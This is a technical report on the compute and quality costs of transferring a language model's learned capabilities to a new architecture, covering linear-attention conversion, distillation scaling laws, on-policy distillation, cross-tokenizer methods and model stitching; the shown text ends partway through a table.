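# The cost of moving learned capabilities into a new model architecture

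## What has to move when a model's architecture changes, and how the cost is counted

An AI language model's architecture is the fixed design of its calculations, including which operations it performs, in what order and at what sizes. Its weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts within that design. The model's skills are stored in the weights, which work only in the architecture they were trained in. When researchers find a better architecture, they must therefore either transfer the old model's skills to it or have a new model learn them again.

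A laboratory with a trained model of 7 billion parameters might want to replace three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a newer type of layer that needs far less memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained a model of that size and design from scratch on up to 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, made the same kind of swap in finished models, one of them also of 7 billion parameters, and used about 3 billion tokens to repair them, roughly 2,000 times fewer. But the converted models were worse at mathematics than the originals, and the two groups started from different models, so the token counts are not directly comparable.

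### The parts of a transformer and the stages of its training

Most current language models are transformers or close relatives. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as a sequence mixer, which moves information between positions in the text, paired with a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. In a transformer, the sequence mixer is attention. Small normalisation steps between modules keep the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, an output head converts a token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

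Attention accounts for about a quarter of the parameters in a typical transformer, and the feed-forward networks account for nearly all the rest, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to training large models.

A laboratory that retrains a model from scratch has to repeat every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for the transformer that Merrill's group later redesigned. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens of selected text heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. The model then trained on a further 50 to 100 billion tokens that included long documents. Post-training made the model usable through fine-tuning on example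 answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to good answers.

### Softmax attention and linear attention

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. At position $t$ it compares the current query with the key of every token so far and outputs a weighted average of their values:

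$$s_{t,i}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad w_{t,i}=\frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{e^{s_{t,1}}+\dots+e^{s_{t,t}}},\qquad o_t=w_{t,1}v_1+\dots+w_{t,t}v_t$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ measures how well token $i$ matches the current query, $w_{t,i}$ is the weight given to that token's value, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to one and can let a single well-matched token dominate the average.

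Each new token brings a new query, and because of the exponential, no finite summary of the old keys can reproduce $\exp(q^\top k)$ exactly for every possible query. The model therefore stores all the earlier keys and values in a KV cache. For a model with 64 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the cache takes 512 kB per token at one byte per number, according to How To Scale Your Model. A document of 100,000 tokens then takes about 50 GB, in addition to the memory for the model itself.

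Linear attention replaces the exponential with a plain product $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is some function that turns one vector into another, and drops the denominator. Now the query no longer depends on the summation and can move outside it:

$$o_t=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top\Big)\phi(q_t)=S_t\,\phi(q_t),\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top$$

$S_t$ is a matrix of fixed size. Each token adds its contribution, after which the model can throw the token's key and value away. Gated DeltaNet refines the update:

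$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, scales down old content. The term with $\beta_t$ partly erases what the state held under the key $k_t$ before writing the new value there. State-space models such as Mamba belong to the same family. Moudgil and colleagues point out that Mamba's recurrence becomes linear attention when its decay factor equals one.

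Merrill and colleagues calculate that, in the Olmo 3 configuration with a text of about 32,000 tokens, one layer of standard softmax attention stores 512 MiB and one Gated DeltaNet layer stores 1.05 MiB. (Many models let groups of attention heads share keys and values, which already reduces the first figure to 128 MiB.) However, Gated DeltaNet is worse at exact recall. Its fixed-size state can carry traces of the whole text, but Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, that individual past tokens are no longer directly retrievable. When Merrill's group gave small models a list of 128 bits and asked for one of them, the model built purely from Gated DeltaNet layers answered correctly 68% of the time, where guessing yields 50%. A hybrid model, which keeps softmax attention in some layers, made no mistakes. For this reason,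 model designers often replace only three in every four softmax layers.

### What such a change leaves intact

Most of the model can be carried over to the new architecture, at least to begin with. In models with 36 layers, Raje and colleagues kept softmax attention in 9 and replaced it with Gated DeltaNet in the other 27. They copied the embeddings, feed-forward networks, normalisation steps and output head unchanged. The old query, key and value matrices supplied initial weights for the Gated DeltaNet layers, so only the gates and a short convolution (a small filter over neighbouring tokens) were new. If attention holds a quarter of the parameters and three quarters of it changes, the swap affects less than a fifth of the weights.

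Replacing a model's attention layers breaks the model because every later layer was trained on the old attention's output, and small errors in 27 layers add up. Raje's group first trained each new layer to match the one it replaced, but the resulting hybrids produced coherent text that was inaccurate and unrelated to the input. The group then had to train all the weights, including the inherited ones. A conversion therefore saves only a starting point for training, and the cost of migration is that of training from there back to a working model.

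Reusing trained weights also limits the designer's choices. Merrill's group trained from scratch, so it could cut the number of attention heads from 32 to 30 and change the vector sizes to match the old model's parameter count and training speed. Resizing a trained model this way means the affected matrices can't simply be copied. Changing the tokenizer is worse in this respect because it affects the embeddings and the output head, which an attention swap does not change.

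### Counting compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nearly all of them come from multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass, in which the model reads a token and makes a prediction, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights to reduce the error. For each matrix this takes two further multiplications of the same size. One gives the correction to the weights themselves; the other gives the error signal for the layer below, so that the calculation can continue downwards. That makes 4 FLOP more per parameter, and for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens:

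$$C_{\text{forward}}\approx 2ND,\qquad C_{\text{training}}\approx 6ND$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute as about $6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For a model of 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, this is $6\times10^{10}\times10^{13}=6\times10^{23}$ FLOP.

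A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, so $N$ includes only the parameters active for a given token. The research organisation Epoch AI also makes this correction.

Distillation trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the old one (the teacher). Training the student takes $6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, and running the teacher on the same tokens takes $2ND$. If both models have 10 billion parameters, distillation on 3 billion tokens takes $8\times10^{10}\times3\times10^{9}$, or $2.4\times10^{20}$ FLOP. If the student also generates the text it trains on, that adds roughly another $2ND$.

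The rule leaves out the compute used to compare queries with keys, which is negligible for short texts but grows with the square of the text length. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that this compute equals the rest once the number of tokens in the text is eight times the dimension of the model's vectors, or about 64,000 tokens for a large model. Small models reach that point at much shorter lengths. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), pre-training a 259-million-parameter model took 27.9 GPU-hours with texts of 512 tokens and 83.4 GPU-hours with texts of 32,000 tokens.

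### Migration ratio and recovery rate

The migration ratio is the compute used to transfer capabilities to a new model, divided by the compute needed to train that model from scratch to the same quality. If the distillation run above fully restored the 10-billion-parameter model, the ratio would be $2.4\times10^{20}$ divided by $6\times10^{23}$, or 0.04%.

The denominator is uncertain because usually nobody has run that training. Using the old model's training as a stand-in can make the denominator too large, since a better architecture may need less. Merrill and colleagues' hybrid reached the same prediction error as its predecessor on 35% fewer tokens; with that saving, the 0.04% becomes 0.06%. A converted model that falls short of the original should also be compared with a from-scratch model that falls equally short, which would need even less training.

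European regulators use a related ratio. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission assumes that a company modifying someone else's general-purpose model becomes its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is $2\times10^{23}$ FLOP, about 800 times the compute used in the distillation run.

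The recovery rate measures how much quality a conversion preserves. It is the converted model's score on a test divided by the original's, so it depends on both the model and the test. Raje and colleagues' conversion of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, recovered 100% on finding facts planted in long texts, 87% on common-sense questions and 83% on mathematics. The mathematics figure is an average. The model kept 95% of the original score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems (92.0 against 96.4), but 71% on the harder 2024 AIME, an American school competition (52.5 against 73.8).

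Chance also inflates the recovery rate. On a four-option test where the original scores 75%, a model that has forgotten everything still gets about 25% by guessing, and so "recovers" a third of the original's score. A recovery rate is hard to interpret without both raw scores. A migration ratio is close to meaningless unless the recovery rate is reported with it.

### Why tokens, FLOP, dollars and days disagree

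Training two models on the same number of tokens can take different amounts of compute, since each token takes ten times as much in a model ten times the size. Even when compute is equal, machine time can differ. In *LinMix* (2026), a standard transformer of 1 billion parameters took 233 GPU-hours to train on 32 billion tokens, and a hybrid of the same nominal size took 272. At 100 million parameters, the hybrid took one and a half times as long as the transformer. Merrill's resized hybrid trained slightly faster than the transformer in early tests, so the extra time depends on the implementation.

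The cost of a given number of FLOP depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, which can vary even between stages of one project. The training described in *EngGPT2* (2026) ran at 21% of peak during pre-training and 8% during mid-training. Mid-training therefore made up about 2% of the FLOP but 5% of the GPU-hours, and so 5% of a bill of roughly €500,000. It took a week because it ran on only 64 GPUs. The long-text stage used a sixth as many GPU-hours as mid-training and finished in about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs.

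Calendar time tracks the other measures of cost least closely. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Post-training took nine of those days, partly because they ran several settings to find the best and partly because the cluster kept failing. They then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which added about 8% to the bill at the same hourly price and 38% to the calendar time.

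The worked example's $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP would take around 18 days on the full cluster at the speed this group achieved, and would cost about $0.9 million.

Adding chips does not always shorten training. Extra chips share the work by processing a larger batch of text between weight updates, but the updates themselves have to happen one after another. Kaplan and colleagues found a critical batch size, which was 1 to 2 million tokens at the end of training for the largest models they studied. Well beyond that size, a larger batch uses more compute and hardly reduces the number of updates. A laboratory short of money will therefore rank migration plans by GPU-hours, and may well choose a different plan from a laboratory in a race, which will rank them by days.

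### Cheaper running and more efficient learning

One advantage of a new architecture is that it can use less memory and run faster, and a converted model has this advantage immediately. Raje and colleagues' hybrids used about a quarter of the original's attention memory on texts of 128,000 tokens and produced text about twice as fast when handling many requests at once.

It can also learn more from each token. Merrill and colleagues measured this by fitting the loss $L$, the model's average prediction error, to a standard formula:

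$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Only $B$, which governs how much data the model needs, differed clearly between the two architectures. It was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, with both exponents fixed at 0.22. The small exponent magnifies this gap, because the tokens needed for a given loss scale with $B^{1/\beta}$. Other things equal, the hybrid therefore needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens. The group's projections, which let the other terms vary, range from 1.3 times fewer at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. The upper end is a long extrapolation, since the fitted models had at most about 1 billion parameters. The full-scale run at 7 billion parameters also favored the hybrid, which needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss and 49% fewer to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

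A converted model benefits from more efficient learning only on tokens trained after the change, since its first 10 trillion were trained at the old rate. The conversion itself is meant only to match the old model. Raje's group deliberately used the original as teacher, to recover lost abilities and not to add new ones. More efficient learning does not justify retraining from scratch merely to match the old model, because a 35% saving still leaves 65% of the first run to do, while conversion takes a fraction of a percent. The efficiency matters when the laboratory plans to train well past the old model's level. How much a converted model would then gain is uncertain, because Merrill's hybrids had the new design from their first token.

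## Training the new model on the old model's outputs

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its modern form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and developers have since used it mostly to compress large models into small ones. The student model needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so the two can have different architectures. Distillation can therefore be used for any migration, even one where no part of the old model fits the new one. But in that case the student starts from random weights and has to learn everything, including basic grammar, from the teacher's outputs.

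### The training target

In ordinary pre-training, the target at each position is the token that came next. If the text reads "the weather was cold", training makes "cold" more likely after "the weather was" but doesn't favor "mild" over "purple". The old model, or teacher, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 30% for "cold", 10% for "mild" and almost nothing for "purple". Researchers call these probabilities soft targets. Hinton's group called the information in the ratios between the wrong tokens' probabilities "dark knowledge".

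A model first computes a score $z_a$ for each token $a$, called a logit, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation can divide the scores by a temperature $\tau$ first. The loss then compares the teacher's probabilities $p^T$ with the student's $p^S$:

$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\tau}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{KD}}=-\tau^2\sum_a p_a^{T}\log p_a^{S}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more, while one below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the weight updates roughly the same size when the temperature changes. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 on language models in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) and got the best students at 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. Their explanation is that most sentences have many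 legitimate continuations, and the student should learn how likely each one is.

Minimising this loss at temperature 1 is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The reverse divergence swaps the two models:

$$\text{forward}=\sum_a p^T_a\log\frac{p^T_a}{p^S_a},\qquad \text{reverse}=\sum_a p^S_a\log\frac{p^S_a}{p^T_a}$$

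Forward and reverse KL divergence can rank the same students differently. Suppose the teacher gives 49.5% to each of two good words and 1% to a bad one. Student A puts 98% on one good word and 1% on each of the others. Student B puts 35% on each good word and 30% on the bad one. The forward KL is 1.59 for A and 0.31 for B, because A nearly rules out a word the teacher often uses. The reverse KL is 0.63 for A and 0.78 for B, because B often picks a word the teacher avoids. Training with forward KL therefore produces students that cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL produces students that stick to something the teacher would write.

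When Busbridge's group distilled a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter student, the student's loss on ordinary text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. The comparison is biased towards forward KL, because both that loss and forward KL heavily penalise a student for giving low probability to plausible text. Reverse KL is more common in post-training, where one good answer is enough.

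A laboratory must also decide how much of the teacher's output to keep. Storing the full probabilities for a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens takes 129 KB per token of text, or roughly 260 petabytes for 2 trillion tokens. In Busbridge and colleagues' tests, keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11. Giving the actual next token a 30% weight in the training loss brought the student's loss back to within 0.01 of full distillation.

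Training the student only on text sampled from the teacher takes the fewest resources. On average, the objective is the same as matching the teacher's full distribution, but each position provides only one sampled token, so the signal is noisier. Using only the teacher's most likely token at each position is worse because it makes the student overconfident.

### A scaling law for distilled students

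Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, worked out how good a student will be for a given teacher, size and amount of text. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some runs they held the teachers fixed and varied the students' size and token count, and in others they held the students fixed and varied the teachers. To the 697 resulting measurements they fitted this law:

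$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss on real text and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N_S$ is the student's parameter count and $D_S$ is the number of distillation tokens. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining symbols are fitted constants.

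The first term, $L_T$, is the loss that an unlimited student with unlimited text would reach, and the rest of the formula is how far the actual student falls short of that. The last bracket has the same form as an ordinary scaling law and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The middle factors measure how hard this teacher is for this student to imitate. These factors are close to zero when the teacher's loss is well above what the student could reach alone, so the student ends up about as good as the teacher. They grow as the teacher improves, and the student falls further behind it. The law matches the measured losses to within about 1%.

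The teacher's size and training affect the law's prediction only through the teacher's loss, $L_T$. Two teachers with the same loss should therefore produce equally good students, even if one is much larger.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

As the teacher improves, the first term of the law falls and the shortfall grows. Beyond some point, the shortfall grows faster than the first term falls, so a stronger teacher produces a weaker student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

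In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the best teacher had about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student in experiments with models of under 3 billion parameters, and they proposed this ratio as a rule. When they then distilled Meta's Llama 2 into a student of 3 billion parameters, the student scored 22.5 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, with the 7-billion-parameter teacher and 18.9 with the 13-billion-parameter teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat the rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has had the ideal amount of training for its size.

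Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, complicate both accounts. They trained 24 teachers and distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The teacher's loss predicted the student's gain on text like the training data, but not on 15 benchmarks. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on 300 billion tokens, improved the student's benchmark average by 4.3% over ordinary training, while an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same amount improved it by only 2.8%, despite having a lower loss.

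A migration usually pairs models of similar size, so the capacity gap is less of a problem than in compression. The more likely problem is that the laboratory wants the new model to surpass its teacher. Lu and Liu found that a weaker teacher can still help if most of the loss comes from predicting the real next token. A teacher with fewer parameters (0.7 billion) and less training (30 billion tokens) than the student still raised the student's benchmark average by 1.3%. But when the student had 8 billion parameters, every smaller teacher made it slightly worse at predicting text like its training data, even though most improved its benchmark results.

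### The bill with and without a teacher

Busbridge and colleagues estimate the compute for a distillation as

$$C\approx 3F(N_S)D_S+F(N_T)\left(\delta_{\text{out}}D_S+3\,\delta_{\text{pre}}D_T\right)$$

$F(N)$ is the compute for a forward pass on one token, about $2N$. $N_T$ is the teacher's parameter count, and $D_T$ is the number of tokens it trained on. One $\delta$ is 1 if the laboratory has to spend compute on generating the teacher's outputs, and the other is 1 if it has to spend compute on training the teacher. Otherwise, each is 0.

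Take a teacher of 10 billion parameters that trained on 10 trillion tokens, which cost $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP. The student has the same size and learns from 200 billion tokens. The switches give four scenarios:

| What the laboratory pays for | $\delta_{\text{out}}$ | $\delta_{\text{pre}}$ | FLOP | Share of the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student, with stored teacher outputs | 0 | 0 | $1.2\times10^{22}$ | 2.0% |
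| Training the student and running the teacher | 1 | 0 | $1.6\times10^{22}$ | 2.7% |
| Training both, with outputs stored for many students | 0 | 1 | $6.12\times10^{23}$ | 102% |
| Training both and running the teacher for one student | 1 | 1 | $6.16\times10^{23}$ | 103% |

A migration normally belongs in the second row, because the old model already exists. In the last two rows, the teacher's training counts towards the compute budget. Busbridge's group found that in this case, at every budget they examined, using all the compute for ordinary training of the student gives a better model. Training a teacher is worthwhile only if the teacher has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching a family of models.

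Distillation from an existing teacher beats ordinary training only up to a certain budget, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, training on real text works better because the teacher's errors don't limit the student.

The fitted constants give a rough idea of what the 2.7% means in practice. With them, the teacher's loss is about 1.82 and the distilled student's is 1.93, compared with 1.97 for ordinary training on the same 200 billion tokens. Ordinary training would need about 370 billion tokens to reach 1.93, so distillation saves nearly half the tokens and, once the compute for running the teacher is included, about a quarter of the compute. The advantage disappears by around a trillion tokens. These figures are extrapolations, since no teacher in the study trained on more than 512 billion tokens.

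To match the teacher on 200 billion tokens, the student would have to learn from each token about 50 times as efficiently as the teacher did. By this estimate, distillation makes learning about 1.8 times as efficient. A better architecture can add to that gain. The hybrid of Merrill and colleagues needed 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor, a factor of 1.5. Together, the two gains multiply to less than 3.

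One of three other things would have to make up the difference. The student could inherit trained weights, as in the conversions of Raje and colleagues, which needed only about 3 billion tokens. The laboratory could aim to match the teacher on only a narrow set of tasks, or the new training text could be far better than the old. Otherwise the 2.7% figure is for a weaker model, and it would be wrong to report it as a migration ratio.

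All the models in Busbridge and colleagues' study used the same attention design, so the data behind their law cannot show whether a student with a different architecture would fall further behind.

### What distillation has saved in pre-training

Google used distillation to pre-train some of its Gemma models, and Apple did the same for its own models. More recently, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) published the full costs of a distillation project in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*. They started from Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and distilled it into models of roughly 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens.

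They ran the teacher once over all the text and stored its 256 likeliest tokens at each position, which filled 1.5 petabytes after compression. All three students then trained on the stored outputs. Running the teacher took $1.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP and training the students $3.0\times10^{22}$, which together make about 12% of the teacher's $3.7\times10^{23}$. (These counts are about half of what the $6ND$ rule gives, for teacher and students alike, so the ratio still holds.)

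The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 61.5 on a set of standard tests, compared with 65.0 for the teacher. The gap was larger on ARC, a set of school science questions, where the student scored 61 and the teacher 72. SmolLM3-3B, a somewhat smaller model trained without a teacher on 11 trillion tokens, averaged 60.9 and took about three times as much compute as training the student and generating the teacher's outputs combined. The students may have needed less compute partly because they trained on the most carefully filtered part of the Apertus data. They differed from the teacher only in the dimensions of their architecture.

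In *Attention Bridge*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used transformers as teachers for students with a different architecture. The students were image classifiers built from Mamba layers and trained from random weights. The table gives the percentage of images that the students classified correctly after training on 1% or 20% of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Training method | Smaller student, 1% | Smaller student, 20% | Larger student, 1% | Larger student, 20% |
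|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.2 | 41.5 | 15.3 | 47.0 |
| Distillation on outputs | 20.4 | 42.7 | 23.3 | 54.0 |
| With internal matching added | 27.8 | 49.4 | 27.3 | 60.7 |

Distillation on outputs worked across architectures and helped most when data was scarce. For the smaller student, the benefit had almost disappeared at 20% of the data, in line with the limit Busbridge and colleagues describe for language models. The best results came from also training the student's internal vectors to match the teacher's queries and keys. This requires access to the teacher's internals, as does the layer-by-layer matching used in conversions.

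### Why errors compound on borrowed text

All of the distillation described so far is off-policy, meaning that the student learns from text with a fixed source, such as web pages or the teacher's own answers. In use, however, the student has to continue text it wrote itself. If it makes a mistake on one token in a thousand, a 500-token answer has a 61% chance of containing no mistakes, but a 5,000-token chain of reasoning has less than a 1% chance. After a mistake, the student is continuing text of a kind it rarely saw in training, so further mistakes become more likely. The teacher's text seldom shows how to recover, because the teacher seldom makes the same mistakes.

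On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company founded by Mira Murati, describes the procedure. The student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher then reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. Each token $y_t$ receives a score:

$$A_t=\log p^{T}(y_t)-\log p^{S}(y_t)$$

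Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. On average, this reduces the reverse KL divergence on the kind of text the student produces. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers, but it usually gives one reward for a whole answer, while the teacher scores every token.

Because this feedback is dense, it saves a great deal of compute. Alibaba's Qwen team started with a model that had already learned from teacher-written answers and scored 55% on the 2024 AIME competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. The distillation figure excludes the compute used to train the stronger teacher, but in a migration the laboratory has already trained the teacher.

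Thinking Machines also compared the method with off-policy distillation. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 answers generated by another model brought its score on the same competition to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%, using about $1.7\times10^{20}$ FLOP. The company estimated that reaching 70% through off-policy distillation instead would take around 2 million answers. This would use 9 times as much compute if the answers already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher still had to generate them.

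On-policy distillation requires a student that already writes well enough for the teacher's scores to be useful. A model with random weights produces gibberish, so a laboratory that starts from random weights needs a long off-policy stage first. On-policy distillation can then transfer reasoning and conduct. It can also repair a converted model, which already has most of its skills.

### What generation adds to the bill

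When the student and teacher are the same size, having the student generate its own training text increases the FLOP needed for distillation by only a quarter, but in practice generation can take up most of the running time.

Generating text is slower than processing finished text because a model can process finished text all at once but has to write new text one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read all the weights from memory. Ten billion weights at two bytes each come to 20 GB, which an Nvidia H100 chip reads in about 6 milliseconds. The calculations for a single token take about 0.02 milliseconds. Writing many answers in parallel lets them share each reading of the weights, but every answer needs its own KV cache, and the batch is finished only when the longest answer is. On a single chip, an answer of 16,000 tokens takes at least a minute and a half.

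Scoring is much quicker, because the teacher processes each finished answer in one pass, but memory can still be a problem. Comparing complete distributions requires storing a number for every vocabulary entry at every position, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For a 16,000-token answer and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is about 5 GB at two bytes per number. Most implementations therefore score only the token the student chose or compare only the student's few most likely tokens.

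A laboratory can avoid most of the waiting by generating the student's answers only once. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had each student answer all the prompts before training and reused those answers throughout, so the teacher scored them only once. This was up to 11.4 times faster than generating fresh answers at every step, and it produced the better student in 14 of 17 pairings, by as much as 13 percentage points on competition mathematics.

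The result depended on how similar the two models were at the start. The group measured this as overlap, the share of the student's 64 most likely tokens that were also among the teacher's 64 most likely. When overlap was low, fresh answers tended to grow longer during training and contain many repeated self-corrections. They became text that the teacher would rarely produce, and the teacher's scores are unreliable on such text. In the three pairings where fresh answers worked better, the overlap was at least 72%.

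A model converted from its teacher's weights may well start with a high overlap, which would favour fresh generation, but none of the 17 students was converted this way. Stored answers also failed when the student was a base model without post-training, because its first answers were too poor to learn from.

Neither form of the method guarantees that the student keeps the teacher's range. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports cases where the student did better with a few attempts at each problem but worse with many. This matters for models that do research, since they can often try many solutions and keep the one that works.

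### When the two models use different tokenizers

The formulas above work only if both models divide text into the same tokens. A new tokenizer breaks them in two ways. First, the vocabularies differ, so the teacher gives probabilities for some tokens that the student does not have. Second, the token boundaries differ, so the tenth token of a sentence may cover different letters in each model. For example, one model might split "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and the other into "unbeliev" and "able".

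Several methods are designed to recover as much of the teacher's signal as possible. *SimCT* (2026) groups tokens into longer units that both models can score. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) assigns each teacher token's probability to the longest student token whose bytes match the start of the teacher token.

The simplest approach has so far done best. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used only the positions where one student token covers exactly the same text as one teacher token, and only the vocabulary that both models share. In three pairings of models from different developers, those positions covered 86% to 97% of the student's tokens. At those positions, the shared vocabulary held about 99% or more of each model's probability.

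The table gives the average score on mathematics and programming tests. ULD, an earlier method, compares the two models' probabilities by rank.

| Method | Qwen to Llama | Granite to Phi | Granite to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 27.0 | 36.6 | 29.6 |
| ULD | 29.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| SimCT | 31.6 | 41.7 | 46.1 |
| Exact matches only | 32.9 | 42.5 | 47.4 |

When Hou and colleagues added a loss for the remaining stretches of text, accuracy fell in all 18 settings they tried, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. A new tokenizer is therefore a modest obstacle for distillation, at least when the student is already a working model. A laboratory can also avoid the obstacle by having the teacher write text and tokenizing it with the student's tokenizer, but it then loses the soft targets.

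## Testing whether two models' internal representations are compatible

A distilled student that starts from random weights has to learn its internal representations from scratch. But two trained models may hold much the same information in their hidden vectors, only in different coordinates. If so, a laboratory might be able to translate between them and reuse whole blocks of trained layers. Model stitching is the standard test of this idea.

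To stitch model A to model B, researchers run the first $\ell$ layers of A on a text, pass the resulting vectors through a small trained map $T$, and finish with the layers of B that come after layer $m$. They freeze all the original weights, so only the map learns. The rise in loss over B on its own is the stitching penalty. Most studies use an affine map, which is one matrix multiplication plus a constant shift:

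$$T(h)=hP+b,\qquad \text{penalty}=L\big(B_{>m}\circ T\circ A_{\le\ell}\big)-L(B)$$

If A's vectors have 2,048 numbers and B's have 4,096, $P$ has $2{,}048\times4{,}096$ entries and $b$ has 4,096, for a total of 8.4 million parameters. That is about 0.1% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. Fitting the map also takes little compute. Running two 10-billion-parameter models over 100 million tokens takes at most $4\times10^{18}$ FLOP, a sixtieth of the compute for the 3-billion-token distillation run in the earlier example, and training the map adds almost nothing.

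Direct matching trains the map to reproduce the vectors that B's own early layers would produce. Task-loss matching trains the map on the final task by sending the error signal back through B's frozen layers. Task-loss matching tends to give better scores but is a less trustworthy test of similarity.

### Stitches between models of the same kind

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained map. The image classifier AlexNet misclassified 43% of test images. When its early layers were replaced with those of another network trained on the same images, without a map, the error exceeded 99%. A trained map brought the error back to 43% when the networks were joined after the first layer, and to 50% after the fifth.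 Early layers were interchangeable even when the other network had been trained to recognise places instead of objects, with an error of 43% after the first layer. The error rose to 65% after the fifth because later layers had specialised.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched together pairs of image networks that had the same architecture but had started from different random weights. The error rose by no more than about 3 percentage points, whichever layer they stitched at. Stitching in early layers trained on 25,000 images even raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000. As a control, they stitched in an untrained network, which did badly, so the map joining the networks had not simply learned the task by itself.

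*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to three pairs of language models. The researchers fitted affine maps in both directions by direct matching on 180,000 samples of web text, and added a penalty that pushed the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the prediction loss of each model and of the stitched combinations.

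| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller first, then larger | Larger first, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
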